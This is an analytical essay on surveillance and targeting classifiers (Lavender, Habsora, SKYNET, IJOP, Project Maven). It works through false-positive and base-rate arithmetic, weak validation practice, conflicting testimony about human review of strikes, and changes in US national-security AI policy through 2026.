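The IDF (2024) published a fuller account in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The account no longer includes the denial about prediction. In it, the IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects information about members of armed groups in Gaza, and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. According to the IDF, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.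 No one may rely solely on a person's presence in the database.

Much of the IDF's account describes what the rules require, while the officers described what people did, so both could be accurate. An officer who glances at a file for 20 seconds and approves it has formally identified the target himself, and the army can truthfully say that no machine selected anyone. The two accounts conflict over whether the army authorised such quick approvals. The officers said that it did, and the IDF says that its regulations do not let any technology identify targets in place of a person. The IDF's account does not include records of how long analysts spent on each file or how often they rejected one, which would do much to settle the question.

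### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026, Abraham and the director Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It won a special jury prize at the Venice Film Festival. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say that they interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, and that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations. The film therefore does not provide 24 new, independent confirmations of the 2024 story.

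The film *NAZA* contains new figures on Lavender. According to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, one interviewee put the system's error rate at 15%. This interviewee, who may be the person in the film who seems to have helped develop Lavender, said it had attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members and had "certainly" recommended attacking thousands of people who did not belong to the group. If 15% of the attributions were wrong, that would be 9,000 to 10,500 phone numbers.

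These figures need not contradict the earlier 37,000 and 10%. One man may have two or three phone numbers, so 37,000 people could easily have 65,000 between them. The threshold may also have changed during the war. But the film's figures come from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the 15% refers to phone numbers, people or some other measure.

The Times of Israel criticized the film's methods. The directors did not ask the IDF for comment before releasing the film, and they rarely indicate how close a speaker was to the events he describes. One interviewee says a strike based on Lavender's analysis killed an elderly woman and her family, but the film gives no date, place or second source. The newspaper also found subtitles that were more definite than what the speakers said. One man says there was an approval of "like, 500 for a single person", which the subtitle renders as an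 approval to kill 500 for one human target.

The IDF first objected that nobody could verify the interviewees' identities, or even whether they had served. Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* summarises the IDF's ten-page response of 1 October 2026. In it, the IDF says that it never planned a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians, and that its directives never automatically authorised putting a fixed number of civilians at risk. It also argues that intelligence officers see only the early stages of a long process.

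This last argument has some force when an intelligence officer talks about casualty limits, which other people apply later. It is much weaker for Lavender, because these officers worked on the early stage, when people are identified. The IDF also repeated that AI "has never independently selected targets", but the officers had said that humans approved its choices with hardly a look, not that it selected targets on its own.

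Death counts cannot show how often targets were misidentified either, since they include people who died because they were near a target. GreatReporter describes a joint investigation by +972, Local Call and the Guardian, which found that an internal Israeli database listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead by May 2025. By then, Gaza's Health Ministry had reported about 53,000 deaths, which would mean that more than 83% of the dead were civilians. Israel rejected the figures, and the database could have left out unidentified fighters. Senior IDF officers have estimated that two or three civilians were killed for every militant, which would make 67% to 75% of the dead civilians.

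### Habsora and the family home

People often confuse Lavender with Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel". According to IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, Habsora helps create target profiles of fixed objects such as buildings, while Lavender helps create profiles of people. The IDF acknowledges that Habsora suggests objects that may have a link to an armed group. It says that the system, which it first used in an operation in 2021, combines data from many sources, and that an analyst must then examine each suggestion independently.

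Outsiders know less about how Habsora works. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses positive-unlabelled learning too. Citing media reports, the organization lists the system's targets as military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Whether to bomb a power target is a policy decision. A more accurate model might find more of them, but they would still be civilian structures.

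The two systems are linked because a man's family home can become a target once the army marks him as a militant. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of marked people and alerts operators when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function. Lavender matches patterns and "Where's Daddy?" locates people, and each can be wrong independently of the other. According to one of the film's interviewees, strikes one night hit the homes of several Hamas company commanders and killed their families while the commanders were out fighting. If this is true, the army identified the commanders correctly but was wrong about where they were.

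Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, made the clearest official statement about the speed of target production. He said the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that in the May 2021 operation "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". GreatReporter points out that these are nominations, so the number of strikes did not necessarily grow at the same rate.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that this capacity determined how Israel fought the war. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war, when the air force had struck 1,500 targets and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, more than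 twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

The exchange is good evidence of pressure to find more targets, and lowering a classifier's threshold is an easy way to find more. But Ben Daniel's further claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI does not follow, since air forces have destroyed cities without any classifier. In the same account, Netanyahu answered Halevi with "I don't care about targets" and an instruction to bring down buildings. A leader who felt that way might have caused much the same destruction with a shorter list. Ben Daniel is more convincing when he says that the tools made the bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

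### From metadata to the words themselves

Lavender is said to rate people on their behaviour, including whom they call and where they go. Israeli military intelligence had also collected huge quantities of intercepted Palestinian communications and was developing a language model to analyse what people said in them, according to a Guardian investigation summarised by the Palestinian newspaper Felesteen. The model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learned from the intercepted Arabic. In September 2025, according to GreatReporter, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit in Israel's Ministry of Defence, after finding evidence for parts of the reporting on the surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls.

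Content could in principle correct some of the mistakes that metadata causes. A journalist's calls and a courier's may look alike in metadata but sound quite different. But a program that misinterprets slang, a joke or a nickname would add new mistakes. In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, officers say that the phrase "daddy's home", picked up from a child's phone, would be enough to trigger an air strike. Such a phrase may be fairly good evidence that a man has come home, but not that he is a militant.

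### The IJOP: suspicion by rule

The IJOP draws on a wider range of records than SKYNET did. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of surveillance systems in several countries, uses the IJOP as a leading example of police software connected to databases unrelated to policing, such as records of second-hand cars. Police officers use a mobile app to enter information about residents and receive instructions to investigate them.

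When Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app in 2019, it found that much of what counted as suspicious could be written as simple rules. The platform alerted police when someone used a phone registered to another person, used more electricity than normal, or left their registered area without permission. A programmer can write such rules without examples of known terrorists. They are more like the questions SKYNET's analysts wrote by hand than like its random forest. The central platform may also have used learned models, which an app on an officer's phone would not necessarily reveal, but the best-documented part of the IJOP does not use machine learning in the way the courier experiment did.

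An advantage of a fixed rule over a learned model is that anyone who sees the rule can understand why it flagged a person and argue that it is a bad rule. The two also fail differently. Lavender is wrong about a man if it marks him as a militant and he is not one. The IJOP may be right that a woman used her brother's phone, and the mistake is then in treating this as a reason to investigate her. The authorities might not consider that a mistake, and no accuracy test on the phone records would detect it.

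According to a leaked police bulletin from June 2017, the IJOP flagged tens of thousands of people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week. The police sent most of them to the internment camps that the government called education and training centres. Chinese officials dismissed the leaked documents as fabricated.

### Three systems compared

| | SKYNET courier experiment | Lavender | IJOP |
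|---|---|---|---|
| Population | About 55 million selectors in Pakistan | Almost every resident of Gaza, according to the officers | Residents of Xinjiang |
| Method | Random forest trained on a few couriers | Probably positive-unlabelled learning; the IDF calls it a database | Largely fixed rules in the part that is documented |
| Output | Ranked list of selectors | Ratings from 1 to 100, with up to 37,000 people marked | Alerts telling police whom to investigate |
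| Consequence | Unknown | Air strikes on homes, according to the officers; the IDF denies that the system selects targets | Investigation and internment |
| Main evidence | The agency's own slides | Unnamed officers, a military presentation and a commander's book | The police app and a leaked bulletin |

The available evidence differs among the three programs. SKYNET's error rates and a description of its test are available, but there is no known victim. Lavender is the subject of detailed testimony about killing, but no published document shows how anyone measured the 10%. The IJOP is the only one with a leaked record connecting its flags to what the authorities then did to people, but it also seems to have depended least on a learned model.

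The systems also differed greatly in how many people they flagged. SKYNET's top 500 made up one selector in 110,000, few enough for a team of analysts to study each one for days. Lavender reportedly listed one resident in sixty. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. Even an hour is a short time to decide whether to bomb someone's home, and at that rate the same officer would need about 18 years.

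## False-positive rates and what they mean for the people flagged

The SKYNET team's best false alarm rate was 0.008%, which is the share of innocent people who were flagged. The share of flagged people who were innocent is a different figure, and it was probably close to 100%.

### Two ways to count mistakes

The false-positive rate, which the NSA slides call the false alarm rate, is the share of innocent cases that a classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of real targets that it fails to flag. A flagged person would care more about precision, the share of flagged cases that are real targets. Precision depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, the share of real targets in the population searched.

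Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, use a medical example. Jeff Jonas was a scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test detects 99% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. In a population of 300 million:

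- 300,000 people have the disease, and the test flags 297,000 of them.
- 299.7 million people do not have it, and the test flags about 3 million of them.

The test is right about 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. But because healthy people far outnumber sick people, only 9% of the roughly 3.3 million people who test positive are ill.

Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols:

precision = base rate × (1 − miss rate) / [base rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

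The calculation is quicker with odds. There is one sick person for every 999 healthy ones. The test is 99 times as likely to flag a sick person as a healthy one (99% against 1%), so among the people it flags, there is one sick person for about every ten healthy ones.

### SKYNET's rates across 55 million phones

At a 50% miss rate, the NSA team's two random forests have false-positive rates of 0.18% and 0.008%, which would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms among 55 million selectors. Precision also depends on the number of couriers in Pakistan, which the slides do not estimate, so the 100 and 1,000 in this table are assumptions.

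| Assumed couriers | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

Even in the best of these cases, nine out of ten flagged phones would belong to people who are not couriers. All four results also depend on the rates measured in the team's small test holding for the whole country.

The press has sometimes mixed up the two rates. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* correctly derived 99,000 false positives from the 0.18% rate, but SiliconANGLE (2016) attributed the same 99,000 to the 0.008% rate, which makes the second forest's false-positive rate seem more than 20 times higher than the one in the slides.

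A forest can have low precision and still have learned something. With 100 couriers, one phone in 550,000 belongs to a courier. The second forest was 6,250 times as likely to flag a courier's phone as a random one (50% against 0.008%), so a flag raises the chance that a phone belongs to a courier to about one in 89. The owner of a flagged phone is still almost certainly not a courier.

### Why Lavender's one in ten is a different measure

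Lavender's reported 10% error rate is a share of the people it marked, so its precision would be 90%. SKYNET's 0.008% is a share of the non-couriers it screened, so the two rates can't be compared directly. If there were 100 couriers in the population, about 99% of the flags from SKYNET's second forest would be wrong.

In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover uses the phrase "10% error rate" for Lavender, which could describe either measure. Here it can't mean the false-positive rate, because 10% of Gaza's innocent residents would be over 200,000 people and the whole list had at most 37,000.

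If 3,700 of the people Lavender marked were not militants, as the officers' figures suggest, its false-positive rate was roughly 0.18% in a population of a little over two million. SKYNET's first forest had the same rate, but its precision, with 100 couriers, would have been 0.05%. The difference in precision between the two programs comes almost entirely from the base rate. If Lavender was right about the other 33,300 people, at least one in 65 residents of Gaza was a militant, whereas the NSA was looking for perhaps one phone in 550,000.

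The 10% error rate also depends on what the army counted as a mistake. According to +972 Magazine, Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. If the army counted these people as militants when it checked the results, the share of people wrongly marked was higher than 10%.

### The rare-target argument

Jonas and Harper published the best-known case against searching a whole population for terrorists, nine years before the SKYNET slides leaked. It runs roughly as follows:

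1. Terrorists are extremely rare.
2. Nobody can build a very accurate classifier for them. Retailers learn from millions of purchases and banks from thousands of known frauds a year, but there are few terrorist attacks, and the plotters prepare for each one differently.
3. When targets are rare, even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real finds. A search for the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 that was 99% accurate would have flagged about 3 million Americans.
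4. Each false alarm takes up investigators' time and exposes an innocent person to surveillance.
5. Therefore, a search of the whole population will do more harm than good.

They proposed starting from known suspects and tracing those suspects' connections. The CIA already knew of two of the hijackers, and one was listed in the San Diego phone book under his own name. Harper (2007) later warned the Senate Judiciary Committee that law-abiding Americans would come under investigation for "entirely lawful and innocent behavior."

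The third premise is simple arithmetic that nobody seriously disputes, but estimates of how many false alarms there would be vary widely. The Wall Street Journal reported a doctoral student's estimate of about 10,000 for every real hit. Munk's figure in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (2017) is ten times higher, and Schneier's in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* is a billion for every plot.

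Schneier's figure is so high because he counted events instead of people. He assumed ten plots, a false-positive rate of 1%, and a trillion events such as calls, purchases and emails. That gives 10 billion false alarms, or more than 30 for every American. An agency that combined each person's events into one score would get far fewer.

By comparison, if there were 100 couriers, SKYNET's two false-positive rates would give 1,980 or 88 false alarms for each courier found. The critics usually assumed a system that caught nearly every terrorist and wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1% of everyone else. The NSA team accepted missing half of the couriers, which allowed a much higher threshold for flagging someone. An agency can make this trade if it needs to find only some couriers, but not if it needs to stop every attack.

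Estimates of false positives can also be inflated when searches are repeated. In 2003, the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, told Congress that monthly searches with 99.9% accuracy could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) replied that this figure could be about ten times too high, because it treats each month's mistakes as unrelated. A classifier would mostly flag the same people again. Fewer people would then be wrongly flagged overall, but a lorry driver, for example, could come under suspicion every month for the same reason.

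Taipale (2007) gave reason to doubt the second premise in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, his testimony at the same hearing as Harper's. He argued that instead of learning from attacks, a model can learn from the more common activities that precede them, such as money transfers, identity theft and recruitment. SKYNET is an example, since couriers travel repeatedly. But the NSA team had only seven known examples to learn from, so Jonas and Harper were right to worry about training data.

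Jonas and Harper also described an experiment by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. In the days after the 2001 attacks, he searched for people in America with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including their ethnicity and religion. His search produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper called this a false positive rate of over 99%, meaning that over 99% of the list was wrong. The other 1,195 people were only 0.0004% of all innocent Americans.

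Asher's list was far better than chance. One person in 240 on it was a hijacker, compared with one in 16 million in the whole country. But he drew it up after the hijackers and their methods were known, and he might have done much worse a month earlier.

### Treating flags as leads

Taipale disputed the fourth premise most directly. He said the false-positive argument wrongly assumes that everyone flagged in a single search would suffer unacceptable consequences. All investigations, he argued, begin with more suspects than culprits and are meant to narrow them down.

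If an analyst spent an hour on each of SKYNET's 4,400 false alarms, the work would take a little over two working years. A large agency can easily commit that much time to finding 50 al-Qaeda couriers. (At the 0.18% rate, it would take about 50 years.) If the analyst wrongly confirmed only one innocent person in 100, 44 innocent people would remain alongside up to 50 couriers, so the check would raise the precision from 1.1% to about 50%.

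Having an analyst review the people flagged catches false positives only if the analyst has information that the model didn't use. An analyst who rechecks a flagged lorry driver's travel records will find that he travels a lot, and may confirm him as a suspect for the same reason that the model flagged him. Getting better information usually requires a greater intrusion, such as listening to his calls, and thousands of innocent people would have to undergo it.

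An agency can also rank people by score and investigate from the top down until it runs out of analysts, rather than investigate everyone above a threshold. Jensen and colleagues criticised opponents of data mining for imagining a system that outputs only yes or no. Jonas himself, in a March 2006 blog post that Taipale quoted, called data mining "quite useful" for deciding which of the hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas to pursue first.

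The SKYNET results give some support to this reply. The share of selectors that were already tasked fell from 6% in the second forest's top 100 to just under 4% in the next 400, so the ranking evidently carried some information.

Ranking phones by score does not solve the base-rate problem, though. Suppose a courier's phone ranks tenth when compared with 100,000 random phones. Nine phones score higher, so about 5,000 would score higher in a population of 55 million, and an agency that looked only at the top 500 would miss him. A larger population contains more innocent people whose habits are unusual enough to outrank a real courier.

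### Searching a smaller group

The strongest reply is to search fewer people. Jonas and Harper allowed for this when they said the results would be useless unless investigators could first narrow the search to data with a high incidence of real terrorist information.

*On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, by Ted Senator, a researcher at the defence contractor SAIC, gives an example in which 3,000 of 300 million people are terrorists. The agency searches only a high-risk 5%, who are ten times as likely as average to be terrorists. This group has 15 million people, including 1,500 terrorists. A first classifier with 99% accuracy flags nearly all of these terrorists and 150,000 innocent people. A second, with 99.9% accuracy, examines only the people flagged and leaves about 1,480 terrorists and 150 innocent people, a precision of about 91%. The other 1,500 terrorists are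 outside the high-risk group, but Senator expected investigators to find most of them by following links from those they had caught.

His calculation depends on the two classifiers making independent mistakes. The second classifier would wrongly flag 15,000 people if it searched the whole high-risk group. If the mistakes are independent, the first classifier also wrongly flagged only 150 of them. If the two classifiers make the same mistakes, the first could have wrongly flagged all 15,000, in which case the precision would fall to 9%.

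The same problem affects any group chosen for its closeness to known suspects. Suppose the NSA had narrowed its search from 55 million phones to 50,000, one per person, including those of all 100 couriers. The base rate would rise from one in 550,000 to one in 500. If the false-positive rate stayed at 0.008%, the forest would find 50 couriers and raise only 4 false alarms, for a precision of 93%.

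The false-positive rate would be higher than 0.008% among people close to a suspect. A suspect's brother may travel with him, call the same people and live in a place where everyone's phone goes dead for hours. Such people resemble couriers much more than a random Pakistani does, so the random forest will flag a larger share of them.

| False-positive rate within the group | False alarms | Precision |
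|---|---|---|
| 0.008% | 4 | 93% |
| 0.18% | 90 | 36% |
| 1% | 499 | 9% |
| 8.8% | 4,400 | 1.1% |

The last row shows the worst case. With the same random forest and threshold, a search of 50,000 of the 55 million people can flag only those whom the full search would also flag, so it can produce at most 4,400 false alarms. If all 4,400 innocent people were close to known suspects, the narrower search would take much less computing but would still flag all of them.

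The truth is probably somewhere in between, though the effect can apparently be large, since the team's centroid detector did much worse against phones that had stayed in the region. The agency could retrain the model to distinguish couriers from their neighbours, but it would need to know which neighbours were innocent. Choosing the group by something the model doesn't measure would also help. Selecting people who often travel between Peshawar and Lahore would add little, because the model already scores travel.

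Jensen and colleagues tried using people's contacts to improve the scores. They simulated a population divided into small groups, in which 2% of the groups were terrorist cells and everyone else was innocent. The first pass gave each person an imperfect score, and the second replaced it with the average of that person's score and their contacts' scores. Innocent people with unusually high scores tended to have low-scoring contacts, so averaging lowered their scores. It raised the scores of cell members who had scored low, because the other members of their cell tended to score higher. The second pass performed better than the first at every threshold.

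They acknowledged that this method is almost no help against someone who acts alone, and that terrorists can avoid calling each other. More importantly, they had assumed that the first pass makes its mistakes at random, which they thought was "almost certainly false" in many real cases. People in the same family or trade share habits, so the first pass may give all of them high scores. Averaging would then confirm the mistake, and an entire group of innocent people would come under suspicion. This could easily happen to an office of reporters who cover militants.

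Their 2% is also far above any realistic figure for a whole country. They say that even extremely high estimates of potential terrorists in the United States come to less than one person in 10,000. Their simulation shows that a second pass can improve a ranking, but it doesn't show that most of the people at the top would be terrorists.

Although they were on opposite sides of this debate, Senator agreed with Jonas and Harper that pattern-based searching was unlikely to be useful as the first step in screening a whole population. He thought it would work better on people already in intelligence databases. The SKYNET courier experiment began with pattern-based screening of a whole population, which all three had warned against.

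### How much error is tolerable

How precise a list needs to be depends on what the agency will do to the people on it. Suppose that acting on a flag does a certain amount of harm if the person is innocent, and a certain amount of good if he is a real target. Acting does more good than harm on average only if

precision > harm / (harm + good)

If a false positive wastes an hour of an analyst's time and finding a courier is worth 500 hours, a precision of 0.2% is enough. With 100 couriers to find, SKYNET's second random forest would easily meet that threshold, but its first would not. Searching someone at an airport is more intrusive, but even there a high error rate can be tolerable. Taipale cites a 1971 case in which a US court accepted the use of a hijacker profile although only 6% of the people selected for searches were armed.

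For detention or killing, the required precision is far higher. Someone who thinks that killing an innocent person does ten times as much harm as killing a militant does good would require a precision of at least 91%, slightly more than the officers reported for Lavender. Jensen and colleagues wrote that reasonable people can disagree about how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, and testing can't settle that. Whatever weights one chooses, a precision of 1.1% would be monstrous for a list of people to kill, though it may be good for a list of leads.

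The formula also leaves out bystanders. Under the upper allowance that two of the officers described, a strike on a correctly identified man could still kill 20 civilians, and a more accurate classifier would not prevent those deaths.

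## Validation: who tests such a model, and against what

All the precision figures for SKYNET depend on two error rates, which the model's builders measured themselves on seven couriers and 100,000 random phones. Validation means checking such claims on cases the model has not learned from. A sound test of a model used to find suspects also needs correct labels, enough real targets, a test population like the one the agency will search, and testers who did not build the model. The NSA team tested on a realistic population, but their test was weak on almost every other requirement.

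### Where the labels come from

Ground truth is the set of labels that testers treat as correct. A doctor testing a new scan can often confirm the diagnosis by surgery, but an intelligence agency rarely has a comparable check, so its ground truth usually consists of what its own analysts already believed.

The SKYNET team assumed that every random selector belonged to an innocent person, which made little difference to the test. With 100 couriers among 55 million phones, a random draw of 100,000 would have about a one-in-six chance of including any couriers. The same assumption would ruin a test of Lavender. If one in 65 Gaza residents was a militant, as the officers' figures imply, 100,000 random residents would include about 1,500 militants, and each one the system correctly flagged would count as a false positive.

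The courier labels are more doubtful. The briefing does not explain how the NSA knew that the seven were couriers. The extra training examples came from a keyword search of old reports, and the team kept only the selectors with "interesting" travel. That filter removed any courier whose travel looked ordinary, so the forest had less chance to learn to recognize such couriers.

### Agreement with earlier suspicion

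The team also took the number of already tasked selectors near the top of the list as a good sign. But the NSA tasks a selector because someone there suspects its user, so the count measures how closely the forest's ranking matches earlier suspicions, whether or not they were correct.

Suppose that analysts tend to task people who travel often between Peshawar and Lahore, and that the forest gives high scores for the same journeys. The top of the list will then be full of tasked selectors even if none of these travellers is a courier. A model whose top 100 were all couriers unknown to the NSA would be what the agency wanted, but it would score zero on this test.

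In a better test, analysts would investigate the 100 highest-scoring untasked selectors mixed with 100 random ones, without seeing the scores. They would investigate all 200 in the same way, using informants, captured documents or other evidence that did not come from phone metadata. If they confirmed 10 couriers among the high scorers and none among the rest, the forest would have identified new couriers. Hiding the scores matters because an analyst who knows that someone ranked near the top will look harder at him and read more into what turns up. The drawback is that the test would put up to 200 people under investigation, nearly all of them innocent.

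### What seven couriers can establish

The team reported its results at a 50% miss rate, but half of seven couriers is not a whole number, so suppose the model missed four. If the true miss rate were 90%, a test on seven couriers would miss four or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 18%, the test would miss four or more about 2.5% of the time. The range from 18% to 90% is called a 95% confidence interval, and the rates within it are reasonably compatible with the result. The same method gives ranges for the false-positive rates.

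| Test result | Compatible true rate | In a search of 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 couriers missed | 18% to 90% | 10 to 82 couriers found, if there are 100 |
| First forest: 180 of 100,000 random phones flagged | 0.15% to 0.21% | 85,000 to 115,000 false alarms |
| Second forest: 8 of 100,000 random phones flagged | 0.003% to 0.016% | 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms |

With 100 couriers in the country, the second forest's precision would be about 4% at the favourable ends of both ranges and 0.1% at the unfavourable ends, compared with the 1.1% calculated earlier. None of these figures would justify treating a flagged person as a courier, so the small sample does not change that conclusion. But the agency could not have known whether it would find most of the couriers or hardly any.

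Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the threshold as fixed in advance. The team chose it by looking at the same seven couriers. Here is an invented case, which lists the number of random phones that outscored each courier:

2, 20, 90, 180, 900, 5,000, 30,000

To catch four of the seven couriers, the team has to lower the threshold to the fourth courier's score, which also flags 180 innocent phones, a false-positive rate of 0.18%. This published figure depends heavily on one man's phone habits. If the fourth courier had behaved slightly more like the third, the rate would have been nearer 0.09%, and if he had behaved slightly more like the fifth, it would have been nearer 0.9%.

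Testing on a million random phones instead of 100,000 would have given a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate at a given threshold, but not of the miss rate. To measure a miss rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, the team would have needed about 100 known al-Qaeda couriers, and an agency that already knew of that many would have had much less need for the program.

### Had the forest already seen the answers?

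The best-known technical criticism of SKYNET came from Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to evidence of human rights abuses. He told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise also told the magazine that such a small training set risked making the results "overly optimistic".

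Ball had been harsher when he spoke to the technology site Ars Technica, which quoted him as calling the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". With the couriers, however, the NSA team held each pair out of training before testing the forest on it. Ball's words would suit a team that had tested a model on its own training data, which a random forest can more or less memorise.

Ball's milder criticism still applies, and the test could have leaked answers in three other ways:

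- One courier may have used two of the seven SIM cards. With one pair set aside, the forest could still have learned his habits from the other, and recognising him again would not show that it could find a stranger.
- A courier's number could easily appear in an NSA report about couriers. If the team did not remove it from the Anchory selectors, the number they had set aside would have gone straight back into the training data. The slides do not mention such a check.
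- The forest also needed examples of innocent people. One slide mentions 100,000 random selectors in connection with training, and another calls them test selectors. If the team used the same ones for both purposes, the forest would have memorised them as innocent and the false-positive rate would be much too low.

The team could have checked the 0.008% false-alarm rate without collecting new data. They had already run the forest on all 55 million selectors, almost none of which belonged to couriers, so they only had to count how many scored above the threshold from the small test. If the rate was right, the count would have been about 4,400. A count of 50,000 would have meant that the small test was badly wrong. The briefing does not include such a count.

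### Average people and difficult people

The test's best feature is its random sample of phones, which came from the population the NSA wanted to search and excluded foreign visitors, whose phones would have made the test too easy.

A low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose one phone in 10,000 belongs to a journalist like Ahmad Zaidan, so a sample of 100,000 contains ten such phones. If the forest flagged eight of the ten and nobody else, its overall false-positive rate would be 0.008%, the figure the team reported, but its rate among journalists would be 80%. To find this out, a tester would have to collect data from a few hundred phones belonging to journalists, lorry drivers, aid workers and others who travel for honest reasons, and report a separate rate for each group.

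The couriers in the test may also have differed from those the agency had yet to find, which is one way to read Ball's word "unrepresentative". If the NSA, like the Israeli army, mostly knew about the careless ones, the real miss rate would be higher than the rate in the test. It would rise further if couriers learned what the agency was looking for and changed their habits, and the June 2012 test would then soon have been out of date.

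### Who could have tested it

The same people built SKYNET's model and presented its error rates. This is normal for early research, and they were fairly candid in calling their results preliminary and including the failures of their first method. But a team has to make dozens of small choices about features, thresholds and test data, and when it wants its project to continue, those choices can produce a flattering result without anyone intending to mislead.

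A separate test office within the agency would have less at stake than the developers and could still see the classified data. It would need its own labelled cases that the developers had never seen, because developers who can consult the test set will end up fitting the model to it. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government, are more independent, but they mostly examine whether staff followed the rules, which does not show whether the model works.

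Outside scientists have the skills to test such a model and are usually independent, but they need security clearances and the agency's cooperation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard were outside partners in SKYNET, which left them poorly placed to evaluate it.

In 2008, four years before the SKYNET briefing, the National Research Council, a scientific body that advised the US government, published *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*. Its committee of scientists, lawyers and former officials recommended that agencies evaluate every program that uses personal data to find terrorists, secret or not, before deployment and at regular intervals afterwards. Agencies would check whether the program had a clear purpose, whether there was experimental evidence that it worked, and whether it would still work at full scale and when people tried to evade it. They would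 also assess its legality and its effects on privacy. A program that passed would begin at a few sites and expand only if it did well there.

The committee concluded that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal. It also recommended that researchers develop these programs on synthetic data, meaning invented records with the statistical properties of real ones, to protect the privacy of innocent people. The SKYNET team instead experimented on the real records of 55 million selectors.

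That recommendation conflicts with the need for a realistic test population. Testers can't learn from invented records how many real lorry drivers a random forest will flag, because that depends on habits the records' inventor may not know about. The committee's phased approach partly addresses this by using real data only after a program has passed the earlier stages. But the committee's report was advisory, so agencies could ignore it.

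### The rules in late 2026

The Biden administration turned some of these ideas into instructions in October 2024. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied the presidential memorandum NSM-25, prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum risk-management practices for others it called "high-impact". Classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist counted as high-impact if it could affect the person's safety or liberty. For these uses, agencies had to assess the risks and data quality, and test the system under realistic conditions. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, adds that the framework required monitoring of high-impact systems.

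As written, these duties would have addressed several weaknesses of the SKYNET test. But they left the work to the agencies, whose chief AI officers could waive the minimum practices. The framework did not set an acceptable false-positive rate for any use.

The duties have apparently lapsed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which according to ExecutiveGov rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which would include the 2024 framework. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz also describes NSM-25 as replaced. Individual agencies may have kept similar requirements in their own policies.

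A more general instruction has now replaced the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the new memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". These goals are reasonable, but someone still has to decide what test a suspect-finding model must pass to meet them.

Observers disagree about the direction of the policy. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it together with an executive order on AI security from the same week and sees a turn towards caution after an initial period of letting companies act freely. Both may be right, because a government can be cautious about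 what advanced models can do while weakening protection for the people its agencies use them to find.

### Judging by deaths: Project Maven in Somalia

If an agency does not publish its tests, outsiders can try to judge a system by what happened after it was introduced. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action, did this in November 2026 for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses computer vision to find objects in drone footage and other imagery. Maven's vision models can pick out a truck, but unlike SKYNET, they do not rate how closely the driver resembles known militants.

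*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the system arrived at an air base there, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the study's main figures, taken from the version in The Intercept.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
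| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
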